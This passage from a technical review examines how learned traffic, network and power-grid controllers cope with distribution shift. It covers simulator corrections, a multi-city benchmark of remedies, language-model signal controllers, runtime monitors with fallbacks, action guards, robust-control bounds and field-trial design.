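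When the traffic itself behaves differently from the simulator, one option is to estimate the simulator's parameters, such as the gap drivers leave, from real trips and train again with the new values. Grounded action transformation corrects the simulator without naming any parameter:

1. The policy runs the real network for a while, and a program fits a forward model, which predicts the real network's next state from the current state and the action.
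2. The program also fits an inverse model of the simulator, which predicts the action that would take the simulator from one given state to another.
3. Training resumes in the simulator. Whenever the policy picks an action, the forward model predicts where the real network would end up. The inverse model finds the action that would bring the simulator closest to that state, and the simulator carries out this action instead.

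If ten seconds of green releases five cars in the simulator but only three on a wet street, the program looks for an action that releases three in the simulator. Such an action may not exist, because a traffic signal has few phases.

Delays between a command and its effect need a different correction. Suppose a controller decides every ten seconds, but a countdown delays each phase change by 20 seconds, so two earlier commands are always pending. A controller that uses only the current queues will request a green for a long queue in the east, then request it again ten seconds later because the queue is still there, although the first request would have been enough. Delay prediction uses a model to predict the queues after the pending commands take effect, and the policy chooses an action for that future state.

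### Leaving the constraints to an optimiser

Some designs leave less of the decision to the learned policy. In the bi-level method of Gammelli and colleagues (2023), a graph neural network outputs a desired next state, such as how many vehicles should be in each district. A conventional optimisation program then finds the flows that come closest to that state at reasonable cost, within the network's limits.

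Suppose a delivery company has seven vans north of a river and three south of it, and the policy's target is four north and six south. The optimiser would send three vans across the bridge. If roadworks allow only two to cross, it sends two, leaving five on each side. The policy doesn't need retraining, because the optimiser uses the bridge's current capacity. But if demand has moved so far south that the best split is now two and eight, the optimiser can't correct the target. The design protects much better against changes in the constraints entered into the program than against changes in what the policy had to learn.

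Gammelli and colleagues tested this division of labour on simulated inventory control and vehicle routing, and found that it scaled and performed much better than learning every flow directly. Alibaba has since deployed a similar division of labour in its replenishment system, but the benefits reported in *DeepStock* don't show how much of the loss from distribution shift it prevents.

### One benchmark for 18 remedies

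Researchers have usually tested each remedy on their own network, against the one problem it was designed for. Al Rafi and colleagues (September 2026) instead tested 18 remedies on a common benchmark, Sim2Signal, which covers Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. The benchmark includes two road networks from each place, one with a single traffic signal and one with several, up to 16.

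Controllers train in the simulator CityFlow and then run in a second simulator, SUMO, which stands in for the real streets. The researchers first calibrated the two so that the same controller had nearly the same average travel time in both, within 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then changed one part of SUMO at a time, in 33 ways:

- Observations (16 settings): random errors in the vehicle counts, dead detectors, detectors that reach only 10 to 100 metres from the stop line, and combinations of these.
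- Delay (4): commands take effect after 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds.
- Phase rules (5): minimum and maximum green times, most of them combined with bans on certain changes of phase, as in American signal plans.
- Driving (4): lightly or heavily loaded vehicles, rain and snow. In snow, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6.
- Objective (4): the city cares about efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness in proportions that the training reward didn't reflect.

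The researchers tested each remedy only on the changes it was built for. They applied the remedies to two learned controllers: DQN, a neural-network version of the Q-learning described earlier, and PressLight, whose reward is modelled on the MaxPressure rule. They made 3,760 runs in total. The 18 remedies do not include adversarial training or MetaLight.

The table gives average travel times in seconds for a few DQN cases that show the range of results and are not typical. "No change" is the untreated controller in SUMO before anything is altered.

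| Change | Network | No change | Untreated | Remedies, best to worst | Fixed-time | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands 20 s late | Tempe, 16 signals | 82 | 554 | 95–390 | 133 | 582 |
| Commands 20 s late | Hangzhou, 1 signal | 114 | 356 | 326–345 | 277 | 505 |
| Errors in counts (standard deviation 10) | Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 1,448 | 135–168 | 183 | 130 |
| Half of detectors likely to be dead | Cologne, 1 signal | 55 | 102 | 213–440 | 114 | 116 |
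| Rain | Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 2,147 | 131–137 | 208 | 288 |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | Cologne, 3 signals | 71 | 250 | 129–407 | 277 | 199 |
| Snow | Cologne, 3 signals | 71 | 257 | 244–266 | 294 | 473 |

(A fixed-time plan runs on its own clock, so its figures for late commands are those without a delay.)

### Late commands did the most harm and were the easiest to fix

Delay caused the highest median loss of any kind of change, and delay prediction removed most of it. On the 16 signals in Tempe, a 20-second delay raised the untreated controller's average travel time from 82 to 554 seconds. With delay prediction, the average was 95 or 96 seconds, depending on the method. The delay itself therefore accounts for at most 13 of the 472 extra seconds, and at least 459 are shift loss.

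The benchmark also includes two controls that show why prediction works. One controller had extra training without any delay, and the other trained with the delay but still acted on the current queues. Their travel times in Tempe were 389 and 390 seconds, respectively, so training with the delay apparently did little to help a controller that didn't know which commands were pending.

Delayed-Q, which simulates the pending commands one after another, beat the untreated controller in all 80 combinations of network, delay and base controller. It always assumed a delay of 20 seconds, even when the true delay was 60 seconds. The size of the benefit varied. At the single signal in Hangzhou, Delayed-Q saved only 29 of the 242 seconds lost to a 20-second delay, and a simple fixed-time plan was faster than any learned controller there.

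MaxPressure did as badly as the uncorrected learned controller in Tempe because it also acts on current queues. A city with countdown signals would have to correct either controller before using it. The fixed-time plan was better than both, but nearly 40 seconds worse than the learned controller with prediction. With a 60-second delay, the fixed-time plan and the corrected controllers were within 7 seconds of each other.

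Restrictions on phase changes did much less damage in the median case, and the damage was largely fixable. The best remedy combined domain randomisation over many invented sets of rules with a mask that replaces a forbidden request with the best allowed one. It beat the untreated controller in 39 of 40 cases and was 1 second slower in the other. Without the mask, SUMO dropped forbidden requests and kept the current phase. On the single signal in Tempe, under the strictest rules, the untreated DQN controller made 226 forbidden requests in an hour that allows 360 decisions.

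### Remedies that made things worse

Results for the other changes were much less consistent. With dead detectors, the untreated DQN controller beat all six remedies in 17 of the 40 cases. Nine of those 17 were among the 20 cases with milder failure rates of 5% or 20%. These rates are realistic; Al Rafi and colleagues cite a study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter sent no data.

At the single signal in Cologne, domain randomisation cut the average travel time from 103 to 68 seconds when each detector had a 20% chance of not working. When the chance was 50%, it raised the time from 102 to 406 seconds. Training had covered failure rates of only 10% to 30%, which may explain part of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because the same remedy helped PressLight at the same crossing with the same 50% rate, cutting its travel time from 86 to 61 seconds.

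Training for robustness can also make a controller worse when the shift does little harm. At Ingolstadt's single signal, the least congested of the ten networks, the untreated DQN controller needed 36 seconds with detectors that reached 100 metres, the same as with perfect observations. After domain randomisation it needed 154 seconds, nearly three times as long as the fixed-time plan.

Changes in driving had some of the largest effects. Rain in Bullhead City brought the untreated DQN controller close to gridlock, with only 95 vehicles getting through in an hour. All four remedies restored the flow to more than 1,300. PressLight was little affected by the same rain, with an average time of 141 seconds, so the collapse was due more to that particular trained network than to wet roads. With heavily loaded vehicles in Cologne, the original version of grounded action transformation increased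 an already long time to 407 seconds, while a version that also models neighbouring crossings halved the untreated time.

In the Cologne snow, by contrast, no remedy saved more than 13 seconds. The time under the fixed-time plan also rose, from 169 to 294 seconds, although that plan has no training to become outdated. When cars accelerate slowly, fewer can cross during a green light, whichever controller sets the signals. Much of the learned controller's loss in snow was therefore probably unavoidable, but the benchmark did not include a controller trained from scratch in snow, which would have tested this.

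Detector failures can hurt a conventional control rule more than a learned controller. In Cologne's three-signal network, a 5% failure rate raised average travel time under MaxPressure to 1,257 seconds, compared with 144 seconds under the DQN controller trained without a remedy and 169 seconds under the fixed-time plan. MaxPressure treats a lane with a failed detector as empty and may never give it a green light.

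Al Rafi and colleagues warn that a remedy can work on one network and fail on another, but they exempt remedies for delays and phase rules. The exemption seems right for Delayed-Q and for randomisation with the mask, but it doesn't hold for every such remedy. At the single signal in Hangzhou, another form of delay prediction raised PressLight's time from 481 to 567 seconds with a 30-second delay. In Tempe, some versions of grounded action transformation made PressLight worse under stricter phase rules.

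### When the objective changes

One remedy for a change in what the city wants is to estimate the new objective. This method trains several trial policies, each for a single goal such as short queues, then runs them in SUMO and records each one's overall score. It uses regression to estimate each goal's weight in the score and retrains the controller with those weights.

At the single signal in Tempe, with the efficiency objective, this remedy raised the DQN controller's score from −0.490 to −0.402. A controller trained directly on the true objective reached −0.342, so the remedy closed about 60% of the gap. Across all the networks, it was the only one of three remedies whose median result improved on doing nothing. But it has an advantage over the other two, which choose only among newly trained policies. It keeps the original policy as a candidate and deploys whichever candidate scores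 best, so it can't do worse than the original in this test.

The fairness objective also shows how hard it is to specify what a city wants. It first penalised queues and differences in the number of vehicles served from each direction. A policy that caused gridlock scored better than a fair one, because it served almost no vehicles from any direction and so the differences were small. The researchers added a penalty for waiting time to prevent this.

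### Is it better to estimate a change or ignore it?

The most effective remedies, according to Al Rafi and colleagues, generally estimate what has changed instead of making the policy insensitive to it. This is plausible, since a controller that knows a lane holds ten cars can do more than one that has learned to manage without the count. But direct comparisons in the benchmark are less clear than the overall conclusion:

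- For faulty observations, reconstructing the true readings had the lowest median loss of the six remedies.
- For changed driving, estimating the parameters and randomising them did about equally well.
- For phase rules, randomisation with the mask came first.

The delay results are the strongest evidence for estimation, but they include no controller trained on randomly varied delays. The result for objectives is partly due to keeping the old policy as a safeguard. These results hardly support a general rule, and an engineer choosing a remedy would do better to start from the specific change expected.

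The benchmark has other limits. It includes no pedestrians, lane closures or changes in demand, and SUMO is much closer to CityFlow than either is to a real street. Apart from the combined detector faults, nearly all the settings change one thing at a time. Every result comes from a single training run with the same random seed, and some of the sequences look erratic, so individual figures deserve little weight. In Bullhead City's three-signal network, for example, cutting detector range from 50 metres to 20 gave the untreated DQN controller less information, yet its time fell from 2,076 seconds to 386, then rose to 1,646 at 10 metres.

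The scoring also favours the remedies. For most changes, a remedy's result is the average of its five best versions out of up to 100 evaluations in SUMO, while the untreated controller is evaluated only once. A city could make the same selection only by trying the versions on its own streets. This makes the cases where remedies backfired more convincing and the successes somewhat less so. Selection alone can't explain a success as large as the one in Tempe, because the two control methods had the same advantage and still took about 390 seconds.

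The fixed-time plan is a weak opponent as well, since it gives every phase 30 seconds regardless of local traffic.

### Controllers built on language models

A large language model has been trained on much text about roads, accidents and ambulances, so it might handle situations that a traffic simulator never produced. Some researchers use such a model to explain an RL controller's decisions, or consult it only when something unusual happens. Others let it choose the signal phases. For example, LLMLight is trained to imitate both an RL controller's choices and explanations written by GPT-4, and CoLLMLight adds information about neighbouring intersections.

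Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained a small, three-billion-parameter language model in two stages. First, it learned from 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or supplied the right signal phase. It produced its own reasoning and earned a reward when its choice matched the experts' choice. Then it controlled a simulated grid of 16 crossings with random traffic and earned rewards for short queues and waits.

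The main tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training on the test networks. These are average travel times in seconds on three traffic datasets from Jinan and two from Hangzhou:

| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 453 | 370 | 385 | 498 | 409 |
| MaxPressure | 274 | 246 | 246 | 290 | 350 |
| CoLLMLight, zero-shot | 281 | 269 | 268 | 298 | 337 |
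| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), zero-shot | 272 | 245 | 244 | 281 | 326 |
| Traffic-R1, zero-shot | 270 | 240 | 238 | 278 | 324 |
| Advanced-CoLight, an RL controller trained on each dataset | 247 | 236 | 243 | 285 | 323 |

Traffic-R1 beat MaxPressure on all five datasets, by 1% to 7%. Advanced-CoLight, an RL controller trained on the test data, had shorter travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five in Zou and colleagues' table, although they write that Traffic-R1 outperformed all such controllers.

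They also report much worse results for five RL controllers trained elsewhere and moved to the test networks. Travel time under Advanced-CoLight, for example, was 100 seconds longer on Jinan 1 when the controller had trained on other traffic. Measuring shift loss requires this kind of comparison, but these figures are not usable as evidence of how badly RL controllers transfer. All the travel times have two decimal places, yet in 24 of 25 cases the moved controller and the specially trained one differ by a whole number of seconds, often a round one such as 100, 200 or 400. Separate simulations would almost never produce this pattern. Whatever its cause, it also reduces confidence in the rest of the table.

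If the other results are sound, Llama's performance is perhaps the most interesting, since it had no special training in signal control and still beat MaxPressure everywhere, though by less than 1% in Jinan. The models receive the number of waiting and approaching vehicles for each phase as text. In one published example, Traffic-R1 picks a phase because 18 vehicles are waiting for it and 13 more are close behind. This is similar to what MaxPressure does with a subtraction, and it would explain why both work on unfamiliar networks, because they respond to the present queues rather than to patterns memorised in training.

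Language models have a clearer advantage when important information comes as text. Traffic-R1 matched the traffic managers' response to 85% of 200 written incident descriptions, such as a school bus loading children in one lane. Two much larger general models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, reached 88% and 93%, and newer models would probably do better. In a simulation where 5% of vehicles were emergency vehicles, the emergency vehicles took 216 seconds on average with Traffic-R1 and 288 with MaxPressure. The comparison doesn't include the conventional solution, a rule that gives an approaching ambulance a green light.

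Traffic-R1 has also controlled real signals at ten crossings in the centre of a large Chinese city that more than 55,000 drivers use each day. For six weeks, it alternated weekly with manual control by the city's operators. In weekday evening peaks, the queue averaged 31.3 with the model and 34.5 without it, a reduction of 9%, and the longest queue was 4% shorter. The operators' daily workload fell from more than two hours to a little over half an hour.

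Safety rules prevented Traffic-R1 from running the signals on its own, so the trial is not a fully direct test of a learned controller. On ordinary days, a separate program forecast the next day's traffic from the previous 30 days, Traffic-R1 drafted a signal plan for that forecast, and human experts approved it. The model made live changes only during incidents, under supervision. Each system ran on at most 15 evenings, and the paper does not report how much queues vary from one evening to the next. Three of its seven authors list an affiliation with PCITECH, a technology company.

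This arrangement also moves the problem of distribution shift to the forecast. If tomorrow's traffic differs from the past month's, the plan will be wrong even if the model's planning is sound, and the city will depend on someone noticing in time.

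## Detecting shift and limiting its damage during operation

Training can't cover every condition that will arise in a network, so operators also need protection while the controller is running. A monitor can detect unfamiliar conditions and hand control to a conventional rule. A safety guard can block or correct individual actions, and the controller can keep learning during operation. Some designs have a proven limit on the damage a shift can do.

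### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, although Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the term has no agreed definition. They distinguish between whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the output is reliable. A traffic signal controller might cope well with its first street parade because the queues are short, yet fail in a rare kind of jam that occurred twice in its training data. A neural network's confidence score is not a dependable test of reliability, because it is often high for wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

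Rotman and colleagues tested monitors of both kinds on Pensieve, the learned video controller that usually performed worse than a simple buffer rule on connections unlike those it was trained on. The buffer rule was the fallback controller in each case.

- **Novelty detection** looks only at the inputs. A program computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest download speeds, and checks whether a short run of these pairs falls inside a boundary drawn around most of the training data. After three alarms in a row, the buffer rule takes over.
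- **Policy disagreement** uses five copies of Pensieve that differ only in their random starting parameters. Each copy gives a probability for every bitrate. The program drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the other three from their average. The buffer rule takes over if the variance of this sum over five decisions stays above a threshold for a set number of decisions.
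- **Value disagreement** works the same way, but with five networks that estimate the expected return of a single policy.

Suppose there are only two bitrates. If the three remaining copies give the lower one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the sum measuring their disagreement is 0.03. If they give it 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87.

Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well when training and test data matched. Under those conditions, Pensieve with a monitor still beat the buffer rule on all six datasets, but the added protection made it perform worse than Pensieve alone.

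In the 30 mismatched tests, every monitor raised the lowest, mean and median scores. Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst case, while value disagreement had higher top scores. Policy disagreement performed worst, and its mean was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained copies learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even on familiar connections and the threshold has to be high.

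Novelty detection, the safest monitor, also took the least time to train, at less than eight seconds compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve. It may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers lengthened its window for the synthetic datasets after finding that the original was too short. It also monitored only download speed, which is a single number. Drawing a boundary around familiar conditions is probably much harder for a power grid with hundreds of measurements.

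### The cost of false alarms

A traffic signal controller that acts every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of them and each alarm triggers a handover, there are about 29 needless handovers a day, or about 1,440 in a city with 50 such signals.

Most alarms are false even with a fairly good monitor, because real shifts are rare. Suppose a controller makes 28,800 decisions in ten days, and conditions are abnormal for one hour, or 120 decisions. A monitor that flags 90% of the abnormal decisions and 1% of the normal ones raises 108 correct alarms and 287 false ones, so 27% of alarms are correct. Staff who find nothing wrong three times out of four may well start to ignore the alarms.

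The damage from false alarms depends on how long the fallback controller runs after each one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a false alarm comes after 50 minutes on average. If the fallback then controls the signal for half an hour, it runs for 30 of every 80 minutes, or nine hours a day, although nothing has changed. The operator would lose more than a third of the learned controller's benefit.

False alarms tend to cluster, because traffic at one moment resembles traffic 30 seconds earlier, and this makes waiting for three alarms in a row less effective. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once a year, and the monitor would still react to a real shift within about two minutes on average. If each false alarm instead has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, there are still three or four needless handovers a day. Operators therefore need to measure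 the false-alarm rate on long, continuous records from their own network. Rotman and colleagues likewise treat the choice of threshold as an empirical question that depends on the balance an operator wants between performance and risk.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

A monitor can also track the state of the network rather than whether the inputs are familiar. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes this arrangement, known as Simplex, for mobile phone networks, where a controller may have between 10 milliseconds and one second to act. The learned policy runs until the network's state approaches the edge of a safe region, and then a verified fallback takes over. Engineers verify the fallback and the switching condition, which are both small and predictable, and do not have to verify the neural network.

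The switch has to happen while the fallback can still prevent the harm. The road in the earlier example holds 20 queuing cars. If the queue grows by two cars per signal cycle and the fallback needs three cycles to stop the growth, six more cars will join, so the switch must happen at 14 cars or fewer. The fallback should probably keep control until the queue is much shorter, say five cars, or the two controllers will keep taking over from each other.

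A more general method computes which states the system could soon reach and hands over control if any of them is unsafe. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a learned controller with this kind of switching logic.

These calculations depend on a model of the network, which can be out of date. If snow makes the queue grow by three cars a cycle and the fallback needs five cycles, the handover should come at five cars, but a switching condition that engineers verified for dry roads would not trigger it until 14.

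The fallback also has to suit the problem that triggered it. In Al Rafi and colleagues' three-signal Cologne network, for example, switching to MaxPressure when a few detectors failed would have made traffic much worse, whereas a fixed-time plan would have been only slightly slower than the learned controller.

### Guards, and actions that are permitted but bad

A safety guard lets the learned controller keep operating but checks each action before it takes effect. If a signal controller tries to end a green after four seconds and the minimum is seven, the guard keeps the light green. If a battery controller commands 60 kilowatts from equipment with a limit of 50, the guard reduces the command to 50. The mask that enforced phase rules in the Sim2Signal benchmark is also a safety guard. Guards also check the learned speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

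The main objection to guards is that they enforce known limits but don't check whether a permitted action is a good one. A guard would allow a long green light for an empty road, or a voltage that stays within its band but wastes energy. After a distribution shift, a controller may make hundreds of such decisions without triggering the guard.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, found failures that ordinary safety limits would have allowed. In one scenario, Park, a learned controller that assigns computing jobs to servers, sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, Sage, a learned congestion controller, slowed to a throughput 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional controller.

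Their system, ReGuard, tries to write rules against bad decisions as well as forbidden ones:

1. A search program varies the network conditions within realistic limits. It looks for conditions in which the learned controller falls furthest behind the best of several reference controllers, most of them conventional rules. Conditions that are hard for every controller don't count.
2. A second program compares the decisions in these cases and marks the states in which the learned controller was too aggressive or too cautious.
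3. A third program turns the marked states into short rules about the current observation. One rule for Park applies when a small job arrives, a slow server has a backlog and a fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job.
4. In service, a matching rule masks some of the choices or nudges the action by a fixed step. If no rule matches, the action goes through unchanged.

The search then runs again on the protected controller to look for remaining weaknesses. The first round of rules closed 79% to 85% of the performance gap for Park, Sage and Pensieve. After three rounds, the average gap that a new search could find for Sage had fallen from 64% to 4%. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases often made it worse, widening Sage's gap by up to 15 times. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision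 and used about 41% of that time without the rules and at most 50% with them.

So a guard can stop a permitted but bad action if someone has already compared it with a better one. This answers part of the objection, but the comparisons took place in the same simulated or emulated networks in which the controllers had trained. Where the real network behaves differently, a rule may not match, or may change the action in the wrong direction. The rules also can't correct a decision if all the reference controllers would have done just as badly. Hè and colleagues left fairness between competing connections to future work, so a rule that makes Sage send faster might help one user but harm others on the same link.

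### Preparing for the worst distribution nearby

In distributionally robust control, the engineer decides at the design stage how large a shift to protect against. The engineer sets this size as a distance ρ and looks for the controller with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution of disturbances within ρ of the training distribution. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If demand is always five vehicles a minute higher than in training, the distance is 5. This measure thus registers a uniform rise in volume, which the divergence between turning shares does not.

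Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, prove a bound for this setting. Let L(K) be the sensitivity of controller K, the most its cost can rise when the disturbance changes by one unit. Then

worst expected cost within ρ ≤ expected cost under the training distribution + L(K)ρ.

Turning the training distribution into the other distribution moves disturbances by at most ρ on average, and each unit of movement adds at most L(K) to the cost.

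Their full theorem also allows for the fact that engineers have only n recorded disturbances. It concerns a controller drawn at random from a distribution Q, which training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E[worst expected cost] ≤ E[average cost on the records + L(K)ρ] + √(2 E[σ(K)²] (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

E is the average over controllers drawn from Q, P is a distribution over controllers that the engineer fixes before seeing the data, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and σ(K) measures the spread of K's cost. The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, that L(K) is finite and that extreme costs are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The square root shrinks as n grows, but L(K)ρ does not, because more data from the old conditions give no information about the new ones.

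This protection can raise the expected cost in ordinary conditions. Suppose controller A has an expected cost of 10 and a sensitivity of 5, while B has an expected cost of 11 and a sensitivity of 2. With ρ = 0.2, the bounds are 11 for A and 11.4 for B, so the engineer picks A. With ρ = 0.5, they are 12.5 and 12, so the engineer picks B, whose expected cost is 10% higher than A's when there is no shift.

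*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) bounds how much robustness raises the cost for linear systems with quadratic costs. If the recorded disturbances are uncorrelated and all have standard deviation s, one of its bounds implies that the robust controller's cost is at most (1 + ρ/s)² times that of the best controller for the recorded conditions. This limit is 21% above the best controller's cost if ρ is a tenth of s, and four times that cost if ρ equals s.

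Collecting more data allows a smaller ρ, but the number of records needed for Martin and Belgioioso's guarantee grows as 1/εᵈ, where ε is the acceptable excess cost and d is the number of random quantities over the whole run. With one disturbance and one measurement error at each of ten steps, d is 20, so halving ε multiplies the number of records by about a million. A real controller may perform well with far fewer records, but the guarantee would not apply to it.

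Choosing ρ is also hard because an engineer seldom knows how large the next shift will be. Sinha and colleagues call this an open problem. In Herceg and Antunes's simulated example, the robust bound held and the bound without L(K)ρ failed, but they had chosen a shift that stayed within ρ.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a network has several controllers, they can choose incompatible actions if each plans for its own worst case. One traffic signal might prepare for a surge from the east while its neighbour prepares for one from the west, even though the two never happen on the same day. The paper's method trains all the controllers against one shared worst case. It performed better than non-robust versions under shift in a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings, and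 in a video game. The guarantee again holds only if the real conditions lie within the set the engineer chose.

Researchers have also applied the approach to power generation and warehouse stock. *Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (2026) describes how to schedule power stations to limit the probability of an unstable grid for every distribution of forecast errors within radius ρ. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) includes an example of stocking a warehouse to prepare for changes in demand.

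### Limiting trust in a forecast

Learning-augmented control aims for nearly optimal results when the learned advice is good and a limited loss when it is bad, without assuming how bad it can be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, combine a conventional controller with forecasts from a machine-learning model. One of their test cases is a charging station for electric cars with a battery whose charge should stay near a target. The action is

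conventional response to the current state + λ × adjustment for the forecast,

where the trust parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. If the conventional response is to charge the battery at 10 kilowatts and the forecast calls for another 40, then λ = 0.5 gives 30.

They measure performance by the competitive ratio, the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost anyone could have achieved with perfect knowledge of the future. With a fixed λ, their theorem states that

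ratio ≤ 1 + min{a(1 − λ)² + bλ²E, a + bλ²F}.

E is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors, and F is a weighted sum of the squared forecasts. The number a depends on the system, and b also depends on the lowest possible cost. The theorem assumes that the system is linear, that the engineer knows its dynamics exactly and can stabilise it, that costs are quadratic, and that the controller observes the full state. Disturbances and forecasts must stay within a fixed bound but can otherwise take any values, even those an opponent chooses to do the most harm.

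For illustration, let a = 1 and bF = 8. The guaranteed ratios are then:

| Trust λ | Perfect forecast | Very bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

Moving from full to half trust in the forecast lowers the worst-case bound from 10 to 4, but allows up to 25% extra cost when the forecast is perfect. Ignoring the forecast gives the best worst-case bound but loses all the benefit of accurate forecasts.

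Li and colleagues also analyse a switch, which follows the forecast fully until the total error passes a threshold and ignores it from then on. In theory, this achieves the best guarantee at both extremes. However, the proof relies on an extremely small threshold, so the controller would abandon a useful forecast after almost any error, just as it would after a false alarm from a shift detector.

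Their preferred method adjusts λ during operation to the value that would have worked best so far. Apart from one term, the bound then never exceeds 1 + a, however bad the forecasts are. The remaining term grows when disturbances or forecasts fluctuate a lot, which may be when conditions are changing. In simulations of the charging station and of a robot following a path, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen in hindsight. In *Learning-Augmented Control*, Li (2025) removes the fluctuation term for linear systems and extends the approach to nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller can still judge a forecast only after the event, so λ always lags behind changes in forecast quality.

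In the linear versions of both approaches, these guarantees hold only if the engineer knows how the network responds to actions, so they cover unexpected demand but not a road slowed by snow. The theorems on learned forecasts also require actions that vary smoothly, so they do not cover signal phases or line switches.

### Updating the controller in service

If a change lasts, neither a guard nor a fallback restores the learned controller's earlier performance, but the operator can update the controller. A cautious procedure would record recent conditions, actions and results, use them to adjust a copy of the controller, test the copy against the old version, and replace the old version only if the copy does better.

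Letting a controller learn during operation reintroduces the risk of exploring on a live network. If 1% of decisions are exploratory, a signal controller that acts every 30 seconds makes about 29 random choices a day, and a grid controller that acts every five minutes makes about three. A guard can block choices that engineers know are dangerous, but a switching action it permits may still start a series of overloads.

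*Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (Yeh, 2026) presents a voltage controller that learns while it runs a local grid whose layout is uncertain. The controller has a finite-mistake guarantee, which limits the total number of mistakes it makes. This guarantee is much more reassuring if each mistake is a brief voltage deviation than if a single mistake could black out a region.

A controller that updates during operation can also learn from wrong data. Suppose a signal controller estimates the number of arrivals per cycle by combining 90% of its old estimate with 10% of the latest count. The true number is 20, but a detector fails and reports zero for ten cycles. The estimate falls to 7, and after the repair it takes 18 cycles to climb back to 18. While the estimate is too low, the road gets too little green time.

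Slower learning makes the estimate less sensitive to false readings but also slower to follow real changes. With a weight of 1% on the latest count, ten false zeros lower the estimate only to 18. But if arrivals fall permanently from 20 to 10, the estimate needs 69 cycles to get halfway there, instead of seven. A football match poses the same dilemma as a broken detector, because the counts are correct but will no longer reflect traffic by midnight. Fast updating is easier to justify for a forecast than for a whole policy. A common example is adaptive load forecasting in power grids.

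An update can also make the controller worse in conditions it already handled well, as retraining did to Sage, because a neural network uses the same parameters in all conditions. The update leaves the other protections out of date too. A novelty detector still fitted to the old training data will raise alarms in conditions the new controller handles well, and rules written to cover the old controller's weaknesses may not cover the new one's. Refitting a novelty detector like the one for Pensieve takes seconds, but retraining five copies of the policy to measure their disagreement would take about 40 hours of computing after every update.

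## Field experiments that compare learned and conventional controllers

A field experiment exposes a controller to every difference between the simulator and the real network, including those nobody thought of. Researchers can't repeat the same rush hour with a different controller, so they usually assign the two controllers at random, as in a drug trial, and compare the averages, but this can give badly wrong results on a network.

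### When treated and untreated users share a network

An ordinary randomised trial assumes that treating one participant does not affect the others. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference. Suppose a ride-hailing company fails to find a driver for 10 of every 100 requests, and a new matching algorithm would cut this to 8 by leaving drivers in more useful places. If a random half of riders get the new algorithm, both halves draw on the same better-placed drivers, and each half might have 9 failures per 100 requests, so the trial would show no difference even though the algorithm reduces failures.

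Interference can also produce an apparent benefit where there is none. If all the new algorithm does is reserve the nearest drivers for its own riders, the treated half might have 8 failures and the untreated half 12. If the algorithm were used everywhere, each half would still have 10.

A switchback experiment avoids this by alternating the controllers over time, so that the whole network uses the same one at any moment. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used at the American ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft divides the week into equal blocks, groups them in pairs, and randomly chooses which block of each pair gets the new algorithm and which gets the old one. It reverses every assignment in the second week, so the trial can compare a Monday morning under one algorithm with a Monday morning under the other. Each region has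 its own random draw.

The blocks can't be too short, because drivers start each one where the previous algorithm left them. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. The team concluded that blocks had to last more than four hours, and it discarded the data around each switch. A region has 168 one-hour blocks a week but only 28 six-hour blocks, and dropping the first three hours of each six-hour block leaves half the data. The trial therefore has to run much longer.

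Switchbacks also don't capture slow reactions. A driver might move to another part of town if a new algorithm were permanent, but has little reason to do so when the experiment alternates between algorithms several times a day.

Video streaming mostly avoids these difficulties. Two viewers on separate connections rarely affect each other, so researchers can randomise individual sessions.

### Learned video controllers against a simple rule

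*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial on Puffer, a public website that streams live American television. The site randomly assigned each visit to one of five controllers, and viewers didn't know which one. The main trial covered about eight months of 2019 and 637,189 streams, totalling 13.1 years of video.

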